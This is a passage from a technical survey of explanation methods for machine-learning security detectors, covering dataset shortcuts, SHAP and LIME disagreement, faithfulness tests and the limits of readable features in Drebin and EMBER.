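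Another model, a random forest, detected attacks that exploit Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that lets an attacker read parts of a server's memory. Its training data came from CIC-IDS-2017, a popular public dataset of simulated attacks. The tree picked out these attacks by the size of the largest packet that the server sent. Without that feature, the total time between the server's packets did almost as well. Both values were unusually high because the attacker in the dataset never closed the connection between messages. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each theft. The forest had caught all of the handful of Heartbleed attacks in the original test data, but it caught none of the new ones.

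For a third model, trained on 4,480 individual bits from packet headers of the same dataset, the tree relied on a field called time to live. Computers set this field to a starting value that depends on their operating system, and each router along the way lowers it by one. In the dataset, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the field's value distinguished the two. Jacobs and colleagues removed the field, retrained the model, and kept removing the leading features until only one group of header bits was left. The F1 score fell only from 0.999 to 0.990.

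The original version of this model had an average F1 score of 0.282 on about 4,000 connections from a university campus and recognised no denial-of-service attacks. This result is weaker evidence for the particular fault than the Heartbleed test, because campus traffic differs from the dataset in many ways, while the new Heartbleed attacks differed mainly in how the connection ended.

In January 2025 the same team, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, published *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, which examines a larger collection of nine models from eight papers, all with F1 scores close to 1. It concludes that none could be trusted outside its original setting, and traces every case to the way researchers had collected, generated, represented or used the training data. Seven of the nine had already appeared in the 2022 study, which described some of the faults only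 as "potential" or "likely". The other two are transformer models for classifying traffic, so newer architectures have not removed the problem. Nine near-perfect models from an informal search cannot show how common such faults are in the field, but they suggest that a near-perfect score on a public dataset is a reason to examine the model more closely.

Neither study repaired the models it examined, though Willinger and colleagues mention a newer procedure that carries out the balancing step listed above by using Trustee's findings to decide which data to collect next. Jacobs and colleagues note that one confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model cannot be trusted, but finding none does not prove that the model is sound.

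### Where explanations misled the developer

In their tutorial, Nadeem and colleagues report that their detector of infected machines, discussed above, had learned to rely on the start times and source ports in its dataset. They found this by explaining the detector's verdicts on 140 connections, of which 100 were correct, 20 were false alarms and 20 were misses. Ordinary feature selection would probably have kept both features because they predict the label so well. But a decision tree with only nine nodes, trained on the same data, showed the same reliance without any explanation method.

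SHAP and LIME disagreed on the top three features 25.5% of the time, by the measure that Nadeem and colleagues used. For the false alarm traced earlier to the connection state 54, SHAP gave that state the largest contribution, 0.23, while LIME gave it a weight of 0.01 and ranked the source port first. Each method had pointed to a different real quirk of the dataset, so a developer using only one would have missed the other quirk. The team left LEMNA out of the comparison because it gave them much less insight into what separated the classes.

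SHAP can show that a state of 54 raised the score, but not how a slightly different value would have changed it. Nadeem and colleagues also found it hard to use the explanations to predict the model's verdict on a new connection, even when it resembled one they had already explained. With the nine-node tree, they could predict the verdict by following the branches.

The tutorial also stops before the last step of the procedure. Nadeem and colleagues did not run the original detector and the one without the two features on traffic from another network, so their view that removing the features was an improvement is plausible but untested.

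### Does the developer have to suspect the fault first?

In all these cases the explanation listed features, and a person had to recognise that one of them made no sense. Nadeem and colleagues knew that a start time is not evidence of an infection. Arp, Quiring and colleagues had identified buffer sizes as a possible problem before they explained the network. The main objection to debugging by attribution is that it may reveal only faults that the developer already suspects.

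*Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (2025) measures how much Windows malware detectors rely on parts of a file where spurious correlations are likely. It applies integrated gradients to neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, and adds up the relevance assigned to three such regions: a legacy header at the start of the file, the unused bytes between sections, and any data appended at the end. It does the same for the section that holds the program's code, which ought to matter. Developers can use the resulting score to compare models, which earlier studies of these detectors did not allow. But the researchers chose the regions in advance from their knowledge of the file format, so the score will not single out a spurious correlation in a region they did not think of.

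Testing the objection properly requires a model with a known fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) built image classifiers with various defects and checked whether explanations exposed them. The explanation methods revealed a model that relied on the background of the picture, but they could not reliably identify training images with wrong labels. Some methods produced nearly the same explanations after the team reset the upper layers of the network to random values, so they could not have exposed a fault there. Human participants who saw the attributions failed to pick out the defective models and relied mainly on whether the predictions were right.

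*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by the same lead author and colleagues, addressed this objection. When the person using the explanation did not know which artefact to look for, attributions and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model did not use, an error that can lead a developer to remove a harmless or even useful feature.

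These results may not carry over fully to security, for two reasons. First, a blur cannot be seen in any single pixel of an image, whereas many quirks in security data have their own column. A developer who sees "start time" at the top of a list does not need to have suspected it beforehand. Second, the VPN case shows that an explanation can lead an expert to a fault they had not specifically suspected. This is stronger evidence, since nothing about byte 49 looks suspicious in advance. Jacobs and colleagues were surprised that three bytes could reproduce every verdict, and this led them to the missing headers.

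However, Jacobs and colleagues were looking for shortcuts, and they knew network traffic well enough to work out what the bytes meant. Neither they nor Nadeem and colleagues planted faults, so their successes don't show how many faults they missed. Adebayo and colleagues could count misses because they had built the defects themselves. An equivalent test in security would give developers detectors with hidden laboratory quirks, provide explanations to only some of the developers, and count how many quirks each group found.

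Some checks for faults require no explanation of the model. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports that a simple classifier scores highly on vulnerability detection using only word counts. Word counts cannot show whether a function is safe, so they must correlate with the dataset's labels for some other reason. A developer can run this check without suspecting a particular feature. It does not identify which words are responsible for the high score, but an attribution could help find them.

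## Faithfulness: whether an explanation describes the model

Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model relied on. Removing a feature because an attribution method ranked it first makes sense only if the model relied on that feature. Faithfulness differs from intelligibility, which is how well the intended reader can understand the explanation. It also differs from truth about the attack, since a model may rely only on start times and source ports, and a faithful explanation would then list only those.

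*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compares two explanations of one verdict by VulDeePecker, a vulnerability detector. The flagged code reserves a buffer for 50 wide characters, uses wmemset to fill a second buffer, and then uses memmove to copy 100 characters from the second buffer into the first, which overflows. LIME highlighted memmove and marked wmemset as evidence against a vulnerability, while integrated gradients highlighted wmemset. A programmer would probably prefer LIME's explanation because it marks the line with the flaw, but that explanation would be wrong about the model if the network reached the correct label for some other reason.

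*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Experts tend to judge by plausibility. Bhusal and colleagues showed a malware specialist the top ten features that eight explanation methods had found for the same PDF classifier. The specialist would use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first. That choice reflects which features the specialist expected and doesn't show whether the network used them.

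The same confusion can affect researchers. Bhusal and colleagues criticise explanation methods for giving weight to features that do not indicate malware, such as the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a PDF. Warnecke and colleagues found the same feature in explanations of a similar classifier and concluded that the network had learned a quirk of the dataset. If they are right, a faithful method has to give that feature weight.

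### The removal test

Nobody has a list of the features that a neural network really relied on, so researchers usually rely on the deletion test mentioned earlier. If an explanation is faithful, removing its highest-ranked features should make the score fall quickly. Warnecke and colleagues call the score that remains descriptive accuracy:

DAₖ(x) = f(x with its k highest-scored features set to zero)

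Here x is the item and f is the classifier's score for the class it originally predicted. Despite the name, a low value is good. He and colleagues use the model prediction drop, for which a high value is good:

MPDₖ(x) = f(x) − f(x with its k highest-scored parts replaced)

The subtraction matters because a classifier's initial confidence varies from item to item. A remaining score of 0.11 is a large drop from 0.96 but a smaller one from 0.55. He and colleagues also let the parts be whole functions of a program, and they replace them with material from harmless files instead of zeros.

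Suppose a malware detector gives a file a risk score of 0.96, and two methods explain the verdict. (These numbers are invented, and both measures use the same replacement.)

| Features deleted | Explanation A | Explanation B | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

After three deletions, descriptive accuracy is 0.11 for A and 0.82 for B. The prediction drops are 0.85 and 0.14, so A is the more faithful explanation. After one deletion, however, B looks slightly better. A's top two features are a permission and the call that needs it, and either one is enough for the detector, so the score falls sharply only after both are deleted. Because the result depends on the number of deletions, k, Warnecke and colleagues plot descriptive accuracy for many values of k and compare the areas under the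 curves. The random column is a control for classifiers that lose confidence whichever features are deleted. Without it, every explanation of such a classifier would look faithful.

The removal test uses only the ranking of the features. A related measure also uses the size of their scores. It replaces random groups of features with baseline values and correlates each group's total attribution with the change in the model's output. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) applies this measure to intrusion alerts.

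### Inputs that no real file would produce

The main objection to the removal test is that deleting features can create a file that could not exist, the same problem described earlier for perturbation-based methods. In Warnecke and colleagues' PDF dataset, integrated gradients ranked pos_page_avg, the average position of the pages, among the most important features for malicious files. Every file in the dataset, harmless or malicious, has this feature, so setting it to zero produces an input unlike anything in the training data. If the score then falls, the cause could be the missing evidence or the unusual input.

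*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model on the rest, and measures the loss of accuracy. The gaps are no longer unfamiliar inputs, because the new model was trained on data that contain them. Brosolo and colleagues' retraining on masked malware images, mentioned above, is similar, but they masked the less important regions.

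ROAR takes a lot of computation, since it repeats the training five times for each method and each level of deletion. If several features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone, and in security data one behaviour often leaves several traces. The bigger problem for debugging is that the retrained model is not the detector the developer wants to understand. ROAR measures how much information the features carry about the label, which may be more than the original detector used.

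*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises later fixes to the deletion test. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining, because the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the class. F-Fidelity and GOAR also try to protect the test from the unusual inputs that deletion creates. Replacing the deleted part with harmless material, as He and colleagues do, is another partial fix. This avoids filling the gap with zeros, but it produces a mixture of two programs, and the borrowed part may contain evidence of its own.

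Network traffic follows rules that make impossible inputs easy to recognise. For example, the largest packet in a connection cannot be smaller than the average one, and a connection that does not use TCP cannot have TCP flags. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules to state the objection as a theorem. Suppose two detectors differ only on impossible inputs, so they give the same results on all real traffic. An explanation method that queries them only with valid inputs must give both the same explanation, but a method that uses impossible inputs can explain them differently.

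Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack on LIME and SHAP that relies on the altered copies being easy to distinguish from real data. An attacker can build a model that detects the copies and sends them to a second, harmless-looking model, so that the explanation reflects the second model's behaviour.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how much the rules matter. They explained three types of classifier on four datasets, once with LIME's usual samples and once with samples that obey the rules. LIME's faithfulness score, a correlation, changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four that involved a neural network. For the neural networks, LIME's average fell from 0.28 to −0.07. When they changed the other methods in the same way, DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, replaced integrated gradients in second place, behind SHAP.

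The experiment shows that a ranking of explanation methods can depend on a choice that many papers treat as a technical detail. It does not establish that LIME gets worse when it follows the rules. The score replaces features with their average values, which can itself break a rule, because the average of a yes-or-no protocol feature is a fraction. The new version of LIME also drew its samples differently, so the rules may not account for the whole change.

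### Six explanation methods on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four neural networks that they rebuilt from published work. Drebin+ classifies Android apps by Drebin's features and had a dataset of 129,013 apps. Mimicus+ is modelled on the PDF classifier that Guo and colleagues used to test LEMNA. DAMD, which takes an app's opcodes as input, had a dataset of only 2,123 apps, and VulDeePecker had one of 39,757 code snippets. The networks' accuracy ranged from 90.8% for VulDeePecker to 99.4% for Mimicus+.

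The comparison used five criteria besides descriptive accuracy:

- Sparsity is the extent to which the scores cluster near zero, leaving few features to examine.
- Completeness means that the method produces a usable explanation for every input. (Bhatt and colleagues used the same word for scores that add up to the model's output.)
- Stability is the overlap between the top features in repeated runs on the same item.
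- Efficiency is the time needed for one explanation.
- Robustness means that an attacker cannot separate the explanation from the verdict.

The table gives averages over the four systems. Lower is better for descriptive accuracy, and higher is better for sparsity and stability.

| Method | Descriptive accuracy | Sparsity | Stability | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
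| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, both of which need access to the network's internals. They rate all six methods weak on robustness, though they note that the known attacks would need more work to handle discrete data such as program code.

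Access to a model's internals helps less consistently than the recommendation suggests. LIME, which doesn't have that access, beat plain gradients on average descriptive accuracy and scored about the same as integrated gradients on VulDeePecker (0.571 against 0.574). LIME also did better than LEMNA on all four systems, although Guo and colleagues had found that LEMNA approximates classifiers more closely. SHAP came last here but first among the neural-network explanations in El-Mahmoud and colleagues' study. The two studies used different data, SHAP versions and replacement values. A developer can't safely assume that the best method in one benchmark will be the most faithful for another detector.

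The differences in stability are large. When Warnecke and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same DAMD app, the runs shared on average fewer than one of their top 50 features. They gave LIME and LEMNA 500 altered copies per item, very few for apps with up to 520,000 features, and this may explain part of the differences. More copies might have made the results steadier, but LEMNA already needed about an hour for the largest app.

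Completeness failed mainly for harmless verdicts. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP need some of their altered copies to receive the opposite label, and deleting features from a harmless app seldom makes it look malicious. For at most a third of the harmless apps in Drebin+, at least 5% of the altered copies received the opposite label. This affects debugging in particular, because a model that misses an attack has labelled it harmless, and the developer may get an empty explanation for that error.

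Warnecke and colleagues then used the explanations to examine the four systems. Mimicus+ relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious PDFs and 6% of the harmless ones. JavaScript is reasonable evidence that a PDF is malicious, but an attacker could evade the classifier by hiding or omitting it. Drebin+ treated a touchscreen, a launcher entry and internet permission as signs of a harmless app, although malicious apps often have them too. Many of the tokens highlighted for VulDeePecker were semicolons, brackets and equals signs.

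The DAMD explanations were more useful to an analyst. In every GoldDream sample, they highlighted the same opcode sequence, from a function that intercepts text messages and phone calls. For one sample, layer-wise relevance propagation left 14 opcodes to inspect, while LEMNA left 2,048. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that all four systems had learned artefacts, but the DAMD cases they describe involve only opcodes linked to malicious functions.

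### Shapley values and the choice of game

The formula behind SHAP makes the problem of deleted features easier to analyse. With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The term v(S) is the classifier's score when it has values only for the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in score from adding feature i to S.

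The formula does not define v(S), so someone has to choose between the two replacement rules described earlier. Interventional SHAP fills the missing positions with values from other files, while conditional SHAP averages the score over files that match the known values.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the application. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the interventional version as natural for debugging and the conditional version as natural for measuring how well a feature predicts the outcome.

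Mohseni and colleagues argue that neither version describes what malware does. In their terms, SHAP explains a game that is defined only once someone has chosen the players, the rule for missing features, the background files and how features map to model inputs. SHAP's mathematical guarantees apply only to that game, and do not show that a highly ranked feature is related to malicious behaviour.

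### A copied feature

Mohseni and colleagues' clearest result concerns redundant features. Suppose a detector uses only one feature, and the data also contain an exact copy that the detector ignores. The average score over all files is 0.30, and the file in question scores 0.90, so there are 0.60 points to distribute. (The numbers are invented.)

| Known features | v(S), conditional | v(S), interventional |
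|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Original only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copy only | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the conditional game, knowing the copy reveals the original, so either one raises the score to 0.90. With two features, each order of joining has a weight of one half:

- Conditional value of the original: ½ (0.90 − 0.30) + ½ (0.90 − 0.90) = 0.30
- Conditional value of the copy: ½ (0.90 − 0.30) + ½ (0.90 − 0.90) = 0.30
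- Interventional value of the original: ½ (0.90 − 0.30) + ½ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60
- Interventional value of the copy: ½ (0.30 − 0.30) + ½ (0.90 − 0.90) = 0

When the data contains m versions of a feature, conditional SHAP gives each version 1/m of the credit, even if the detector never uses it. With two versions, an unused one therefore receives half the credit.

To test this, Mohseni and colleagues copied 20 features in EMBER-2018, a public dataset of features from Windows programs. They then explained detectors built with LightGBM and XGBoost, two tools for training large collections of decision trees. With LightGBM, the total attribution of the 20 original features fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a 49.5% drop, close to the predicted 50%. The copies received 2.262.

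They then increased the number of copies from 0 to 100. With LightGBM, the originals' loss of attribution settled between 40% and 50%, with a mean of 44.6%. With XGBoost, the results were very uneven. Some groups of features lost over 80% of their attribution while a few briefly gained, so the mean loss was 37.9% but the median only 28.9%. Accuracy did not change with either tool.

### Was the detector really fixed?

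Mohseni and colleagues state that they held the detectors fixed, so any change in attribution must come from the explanation. But a detector trained before the copies existed has no trees that split on them. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that interventional Shapley values are zero for a feature on which no tree splits. The same is true of path-dependent TreeSHAP, a fast variant of SHAP for tree models. If the trees had stayed the same, both methods would have given the copies zero attribution.

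Mohseni and colleagues' explanation of the sweep also implies that the trees changed. They attribute LightGBM's plateau to additional copies entering few or no splits, and XGBoost's swings to how it breaks ties between identical columns. A learner chooses splits and breaks ties during training, so "fixed" can mean that the algorithm, settings and accuracy stayed the same, but not that the detector did.

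This weakens the experiment as a test of the proof, which assumes a detector that does not use the copy. The new detectors did use the copies, so an explanation that divides credit between the original feature and its copies describes them faithfully. The plateau is also hard to reconcile with conditional SHAP, which would assign credit to every copy whether or not a tree splits on it. Under conditional SHAP, an original with ten copies should have lost 91% of its attribution, about twice what LightGBM's originals lost.

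The proof is still valid, and the experiment still shows a practical problem. Two detectors with the same accuracy and information can give one behaviour very different scores, depending on how many columns record it. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* offers better evidence that the method can change the explanation of an unchanged function. It constructs two decision trees that have different branches but return the same output for every input. Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks their features differently, while interventional TreeSHAP gives both trees the same values.

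Real security features usually overlap only in part rather than being exact copies, and Mohseni and colleagues have two further proofs for that case. The first covers the error mentioned earlier, in which conditional SHAP credits an unused feature because it helps to predict a used one. The second shows that this credit can change sign between two datasets. For example, if a pattern of strings is common in packed malware in one collection and in harmless installers in another, it could count towards a malicious verdict in the first and against it in the second, even with the same detector and the same file.

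The features of Windows programs depend on one another, so the conditions for both results occur in real data. But Mohseni and colleagues measured only this dependence, not how often SHAP assigns importance to an unused feature or reverses a sign in practice.

### What the failures cost

When an explanation spreads credit over redundant features, a developer who reads only the top of the list can miss a shortcut because each of its columns ranks too low. Adding up the scores of correlated features before ranking them helps. To an analyst, a behaviour recorded in five columns may appear less important than one recorded in a single column, or the five columns may fill the list and crowd out everything else.

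An explanation that credits a feature the model does not use wastes a developer's time. They delete the column, retrain, and find that the model behaves as before. The same error may not harm an analyst, and could even help. If the unused feature indicates that the program is packed, that is a real property of the file and worth investigating. The error does harm when the analyst is deciding whether to overrule the detector, because the explanation then cites a feature that did not affect the detector's decision.

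A reversed sign is more dangerous for the analyst, who may read a negative score as evidence that the file is harmless and dismiss the alert. A developer who updates the background data and sees a sign change may conclude that the model has changed. The developer can check whether it has by explaining the old and new models with the same background files.

Explanations based on impossible inputs can lead a developer to investigate behaviour that no real file would trigger. Some unusual inputs still deserve attention in security because attackers deliberately build malformed files, but a connection whose largest packet is smaller than its average packet cannot exist. An analyst who receives only a list of features cannot tell whether impossible inputs influenced it.

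Unstable methods also affect developers and analysts differently. A developer can run the method many times and average the results, or switch to integrated gradients. An analyst usually sees a single run, and a colleague who opens the same alert may see different features. If the detector belongs to an outside vendor, the analyst may also lack the access to its internals that the methods recommended by Warnecke and colleagues require. For that case, Warnecke and colleagues suggest training a substitute network on the detector's outputs and explaining the substitute. In their test, the top ten features for the substitute and the original overlapped by about 70% for Drebin+ and 55% for Mimicus+.

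## Pattern-based classifiers: readable features that carry limited meaning

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can contain little information about an attack, because it is limited to what the classifier's features record. He et al. use the term "semantic capacity" for how much an explanation can express about the risky behaviour. The more a developer condenses a file before giving it to the model, the lower the semantic capacity.

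In a pattern-based classifier, experts choose which properties to record, such as requested permissions. A data-driven classifier takes in raw program elements, such as instructions or code tokens, without expert selection. Drebin and the PDF classifier Mimicus+ are pattern-based, while DAMD and VulDeePecker are data-driven. DR-VGG, a Windows malware detector, shows that the boundary is not sharp. He et al. count it as data-driven because it keeps the program's basic blocks, but it describes each block with 18 hand-chosen statistics.

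### Why the explanation cannot exceed the features

He and colleagues' case against pattern-based classifiers as a source of explanations has three steps:

1. As noted earlier, an attribution method can only rank what the features record.
2. Experts discarded information about the file when they chose the features.
3. The explanation can therefore only return patterns that experts already knew, which is too shallow for a complex task such as reverse engineering.

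The premise about attribution is sound, but it does not cover everything that a tool might add afterwards, such as a description from a manual or information looked up in the original file. The premise about discarded information is also sound, though data-driven classifiers discard some information too.

The conclusion is too strong. An analyst may know exactly what the permission SEND_SMS means without knowing that this particular app requests it, so a familiar pattern can still tell the analyst something new about the file. Also, in Drebin, experts chose the categories but not the individual strings. They decided to record network addresses, but the address lebar.gicp.net came from the apps and its weight came from training, so no expert had to know about that server beforehand.

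### How Drebin turns weights into sentences

Arp and colleagues chose each of Drebin's eight feature sets for a reason and wrote a sentence template for each. The last column of the table below shows the templates filled in with examples.

| Feature set | Why it might reveal malware | Sentence for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | GPS and network access together allow an app to leak locations | App uses hardware feature camera |
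| Requested permissions | Malware requests some permissions more often than other apps do | App requests permission to access contacts |
| App components | Variants of a malware family often reuse names | App contains suspicious component X |
| Filtered intents | Malware often waits for a system event, such as the phone starting up | Action is triggered by BOOT_COMPLETED |
| Restricted API calls | A call without the matching permission may mean that the app bypasses Android's controls | App calls function X to access Y |
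| Used permissions | Several calls can need the same permission, so this gives a broader view | App uses permissions X to access Y |
| Suspicious API calls | Some calls read sensitive data, run commands or help to hide code | App uses suspicious API call Runtime.exec |
| Network addresses | Malware contacts servers to fetch commands or deliver stolen data | Communication with host lebar.gicp.net |

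Drebin fills in the templates only for the strings that add the largest weights to the app's score. For Android's own permissions, it uses lightly edited descriptions from the Android documentation. Permissions defined by an app's developer get a generic sentence, and features common in malware, such as SEND_SMS, get individual descriptions. Some of the meaning in the explanation therefore comes from outside the model.

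Drebin's selection of features is useful in itself. One GoldDream sample requested 16 permissions, a list that many phone owners would accept without reading, and Drebin reduced it to a few relevant lines. But the line with the largest weight is not always the most informative. For the DroidKungFu family, the system event SIG_STR had the largest average weight (2.02), followed by the string system/bin/su (1.30). Drawing on earlier analyses of the family, Arp and colleagues explain that the malware uses the event to start a service in the background, and that the string comes from its attempt to take full control of the phone. A reader who didn't know those analyses would learn from the top line only that the app does something when SIG_STR occurs.

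In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the detector and trained it on apps from 2017, 2018 and 2019, and on a reconstruction of the original dataset. Component names and network addresses made up about 89% or more of the features in all four datasets. A component name is easy to read, but the app's developer can choose it freely, so it need not mean anything outside that app. When Daoudi and colleagues changed one such name in a malicious app, the app still worked, but Drebin no longer detected it. For the detector's developer, this is a serious weakness in the model, but an analyst may still find the name useful because it can link the sample to a known malware family.

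They also found that a list of the highest-weighted features doesn't show how many features counted towards the verdict. That number ranged from four to more than a hundred per malicious app, so a top-five list could include all the evidence against one app and only a small part of the evidence against another. The lists also varied within malware families. Across 142 DroidKungFu samples, the top-five lists contained 48 different features.

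Mimicus+ has the same limits for PDF files. Its 135 features are statistics about the document's structure, and He and colleagues trace them to a 2012 detector by Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou. That detector used a random forest, which He and colleagues call intrinsically interpretable, although Nadeem and colleagues class random forests as black boxes. The features have readable names, but a name such as "average position of images" does not suggest any attack. The presence of JavaScript is more suggestive, but an analyst would still have to read the script to learn what it does.

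### What three features leave unknown

Suppose Drebin flags a flashlight app and gives the three largest weights to the features BOOT_COMPLETED, SEND_SMS and Runtime.exec. He and colleagues use these three features to illustrate the patterns that Drebin records.

| Feature | What the analyst can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| BOOT_COMPLETED | The app asks Android to notify it when the phone has started | Which part of the app responds, and what it does |
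| SEND_SMS | The app requests permission to send text messages | Whether it ever sends one, to which number and with what content |
| Runtime.exec | The code contains a call that runs an external command | Where the call is, what triggers it and which command it runs |

Nothing connects these three features, so they don't establish that the app starts with the phone, runs a command and sends the result by text message. The app might use the boot notification only to restore a setting, the command might check the free storage, and the permission might be left over from an older version. Drebin would give the features the same weights whether or not they were part of one attack.

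The feature SEND_SMS fits at least two attacks. Arp and colleagues associate it with messages to premium numbers, while He and colleagues describe it as a way to send out sensitive data. An analyst would respond differently to billing fraud and data theft, but this feature alone cannot distinguish them.

The permission is also weaker evidence of malware than it seems, because most apps that requested it in the reconstructed Drebin dataset were harmless. Daoudi and colleagues found it in 53.4% of the 5,560 malicious apps and 4.3% of the 123,453 harmless ones, which is roughly 3,000 malicious apps and 5,300 harmless ones. When they trained a detector on this feature alone, it found no malware, probably because labelling every app that requested the permission as malware would have been wrong more often than right.

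Drebin builds its explanation from strings that an app contains, so it cannot list a missing string as evidence. In the 2019 dataset, the most informative single feature was a call named getSystemService, whose absence suggested malware because it was present in 97.7% of harmless apps but only 17.3% of malicious ones. This pattern may reflect the dataset more than malware in general, since one family made up 78.6% of that year's malicious apps.

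For the flashlight app, the explanation mainly gives the analyst search terms. The analyst can open the manifest to find the component that receives the boot notification, then search the code for Runtime.exec and read the surrounding code. This is a better start than an unexplained label, but the analyst still has to do most of the investigation.

### EMBER: simple features without readable names

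Most of the evidence about readable features comes from studies of phone software. Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis*, found that research on explainable malware detection concentrates on Android. Windows programs have no equivalent of the permissions in an Android manifest, and a popular feature set for them includes simple features that experts chose but nobody can read.

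In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) released features from 1.1 million Windows programs in a readable raw form, partly to support research on explanations. They also released code that converts the features into a fixed-length list of numbers for the model. The first version of the dataset has eight groups of features, and its list has 2,351 numbers according to He and colleagues. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) gives the length as 2,381 because a second version added another group.

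| Group | Readable raw form | What an attribution score points to |
|---|---|---|
| General information | File size, number of imported functions, whether the file has a signature | A named property |
| Header | Timestamp, target machine, version numbers | A named property or a hashed position |
| Imported functions | Names of functions and their libraries | A hashed position |
| Exported functions | Names of functions | A hashed position |
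| Sections | Name, size and properties of each part of the file | A hashed position |
| Byte histogram | Count of each of the 256 byte values | A byte value |
| Byte-entropy histogram | Byte values paired with how random the surrounding bytes look | A combination of the two |
| Strings | Number of web addresses, file paths and other text | A named count |

The hashed positions come from a technique called the hashing trick. Programs can import so many different functions that giving each one its own position would make the list very long. EMBER instead uses a fixed formula to assign each name, such as kernel32.dll:CreateFileMappingA, to one of 1,024 positions, so different functions can share a position. If an attribution method gives position 611 a high score, an analyst cannot tell from the number alone which function was responsible.

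He and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot recover what hashing discards, which is true if the tool has only the list of numbers. A tool that also keeps the raw features can apply the formula to the file's imports and see which fall in position 611. The example file in Anderson and Roth's paper imports 41 functions. If the formula spreads names evenly, each has about a 4% chance of sharing its position with another function from the same file, so the lookup would usually produce a single name. That name may still mislead, because the model learned how to treat position 611 from every function that fell there during training, and its response may be due to a different function that malware uses and this file does not.

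Suppose a classifier uses a byte histogram, and an explanation shows that it flagged a file because the byte 0x8B makes up 3% of it. This is easy to read, but the histogram does not record where those bytes are or whether they belong to code, text or an image. Knowing the raw count does not help, because it lacks the same information.

EMBER is still in use, and *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) runs its experiments on an extended version of the 2018 data. The current successor is *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 3.2 million files in six formats, collected between September 2023 and December 2024. It represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers. Several of the added features are readable, including searches for 76 strings or string patterns that may indicate behaviour, 88 features for errors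 and warnings that occur when software parses the file, and details of the file's digital signature, such as whether the certificate is self-signed. Other added features are not readable because they are produced by hashing the entries of a header that records how the program was built.

For files other than Windows programs, only 696 of the numbers are used, covering general properties, strings and the two histograms. A detector trained on these features still separated malicious from harmless PDFs with an area under the ROC curve of 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A detector apparently doesn't need features that describe behaviour to be highly accurate.

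Joyce and colleagues also tested whether the features could predict what malware does. Their general detector caught 94.48% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%. But when they trained classifiers to predict 92 behaviour tags, such as "ransomware", average precision was only 9.8% and average recall 52.5%. Low semantic capacity would produce this pattern, in which the features indicate that a file is malicious much better than they indicate what it does. But the low scores could have other causes. Many tags had few training examples, the averages count rare tags as heavily as common ones, and Joyce and colleagues did not tune the classifiers. They attribute the scores to limited training data and the difficulty of the tasks.

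### Adding meaning to the features

Researchers have tried two ways of making pattern-based explanations more useful. One keeps ordinary features but translates the important ones into a description of behaviour. The other selects only features that already describe behaviour.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why an Android App is Classified as Malware?*, took the route of translation with a system called XMal. It starts with 158 features, 97 API calls and 61 permissions, which they selected from 2,114. An attention layer, a part of the neural network that learns how much of each input to pass on, gives every feature a weight that depends on the other features:

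eⱼ = Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Here xₖ is one if the app has feature k and zero otherwise, wₖⱼ is a learned link between features k and j, and αⱼ is the attention weight of feature j. The rest of the network receives αⱼxⱼ and produces the verdict. XMal then takes the six features with the largest attention weights among those present in the app and turns them into text:

1. It replaces each feature with a short meaning based on the Android documentation. READ_CONTACTS becomes "collect contacts".
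2. It merges duplicates and combines similar meanings, such as collecting contacts and collecting text messages.
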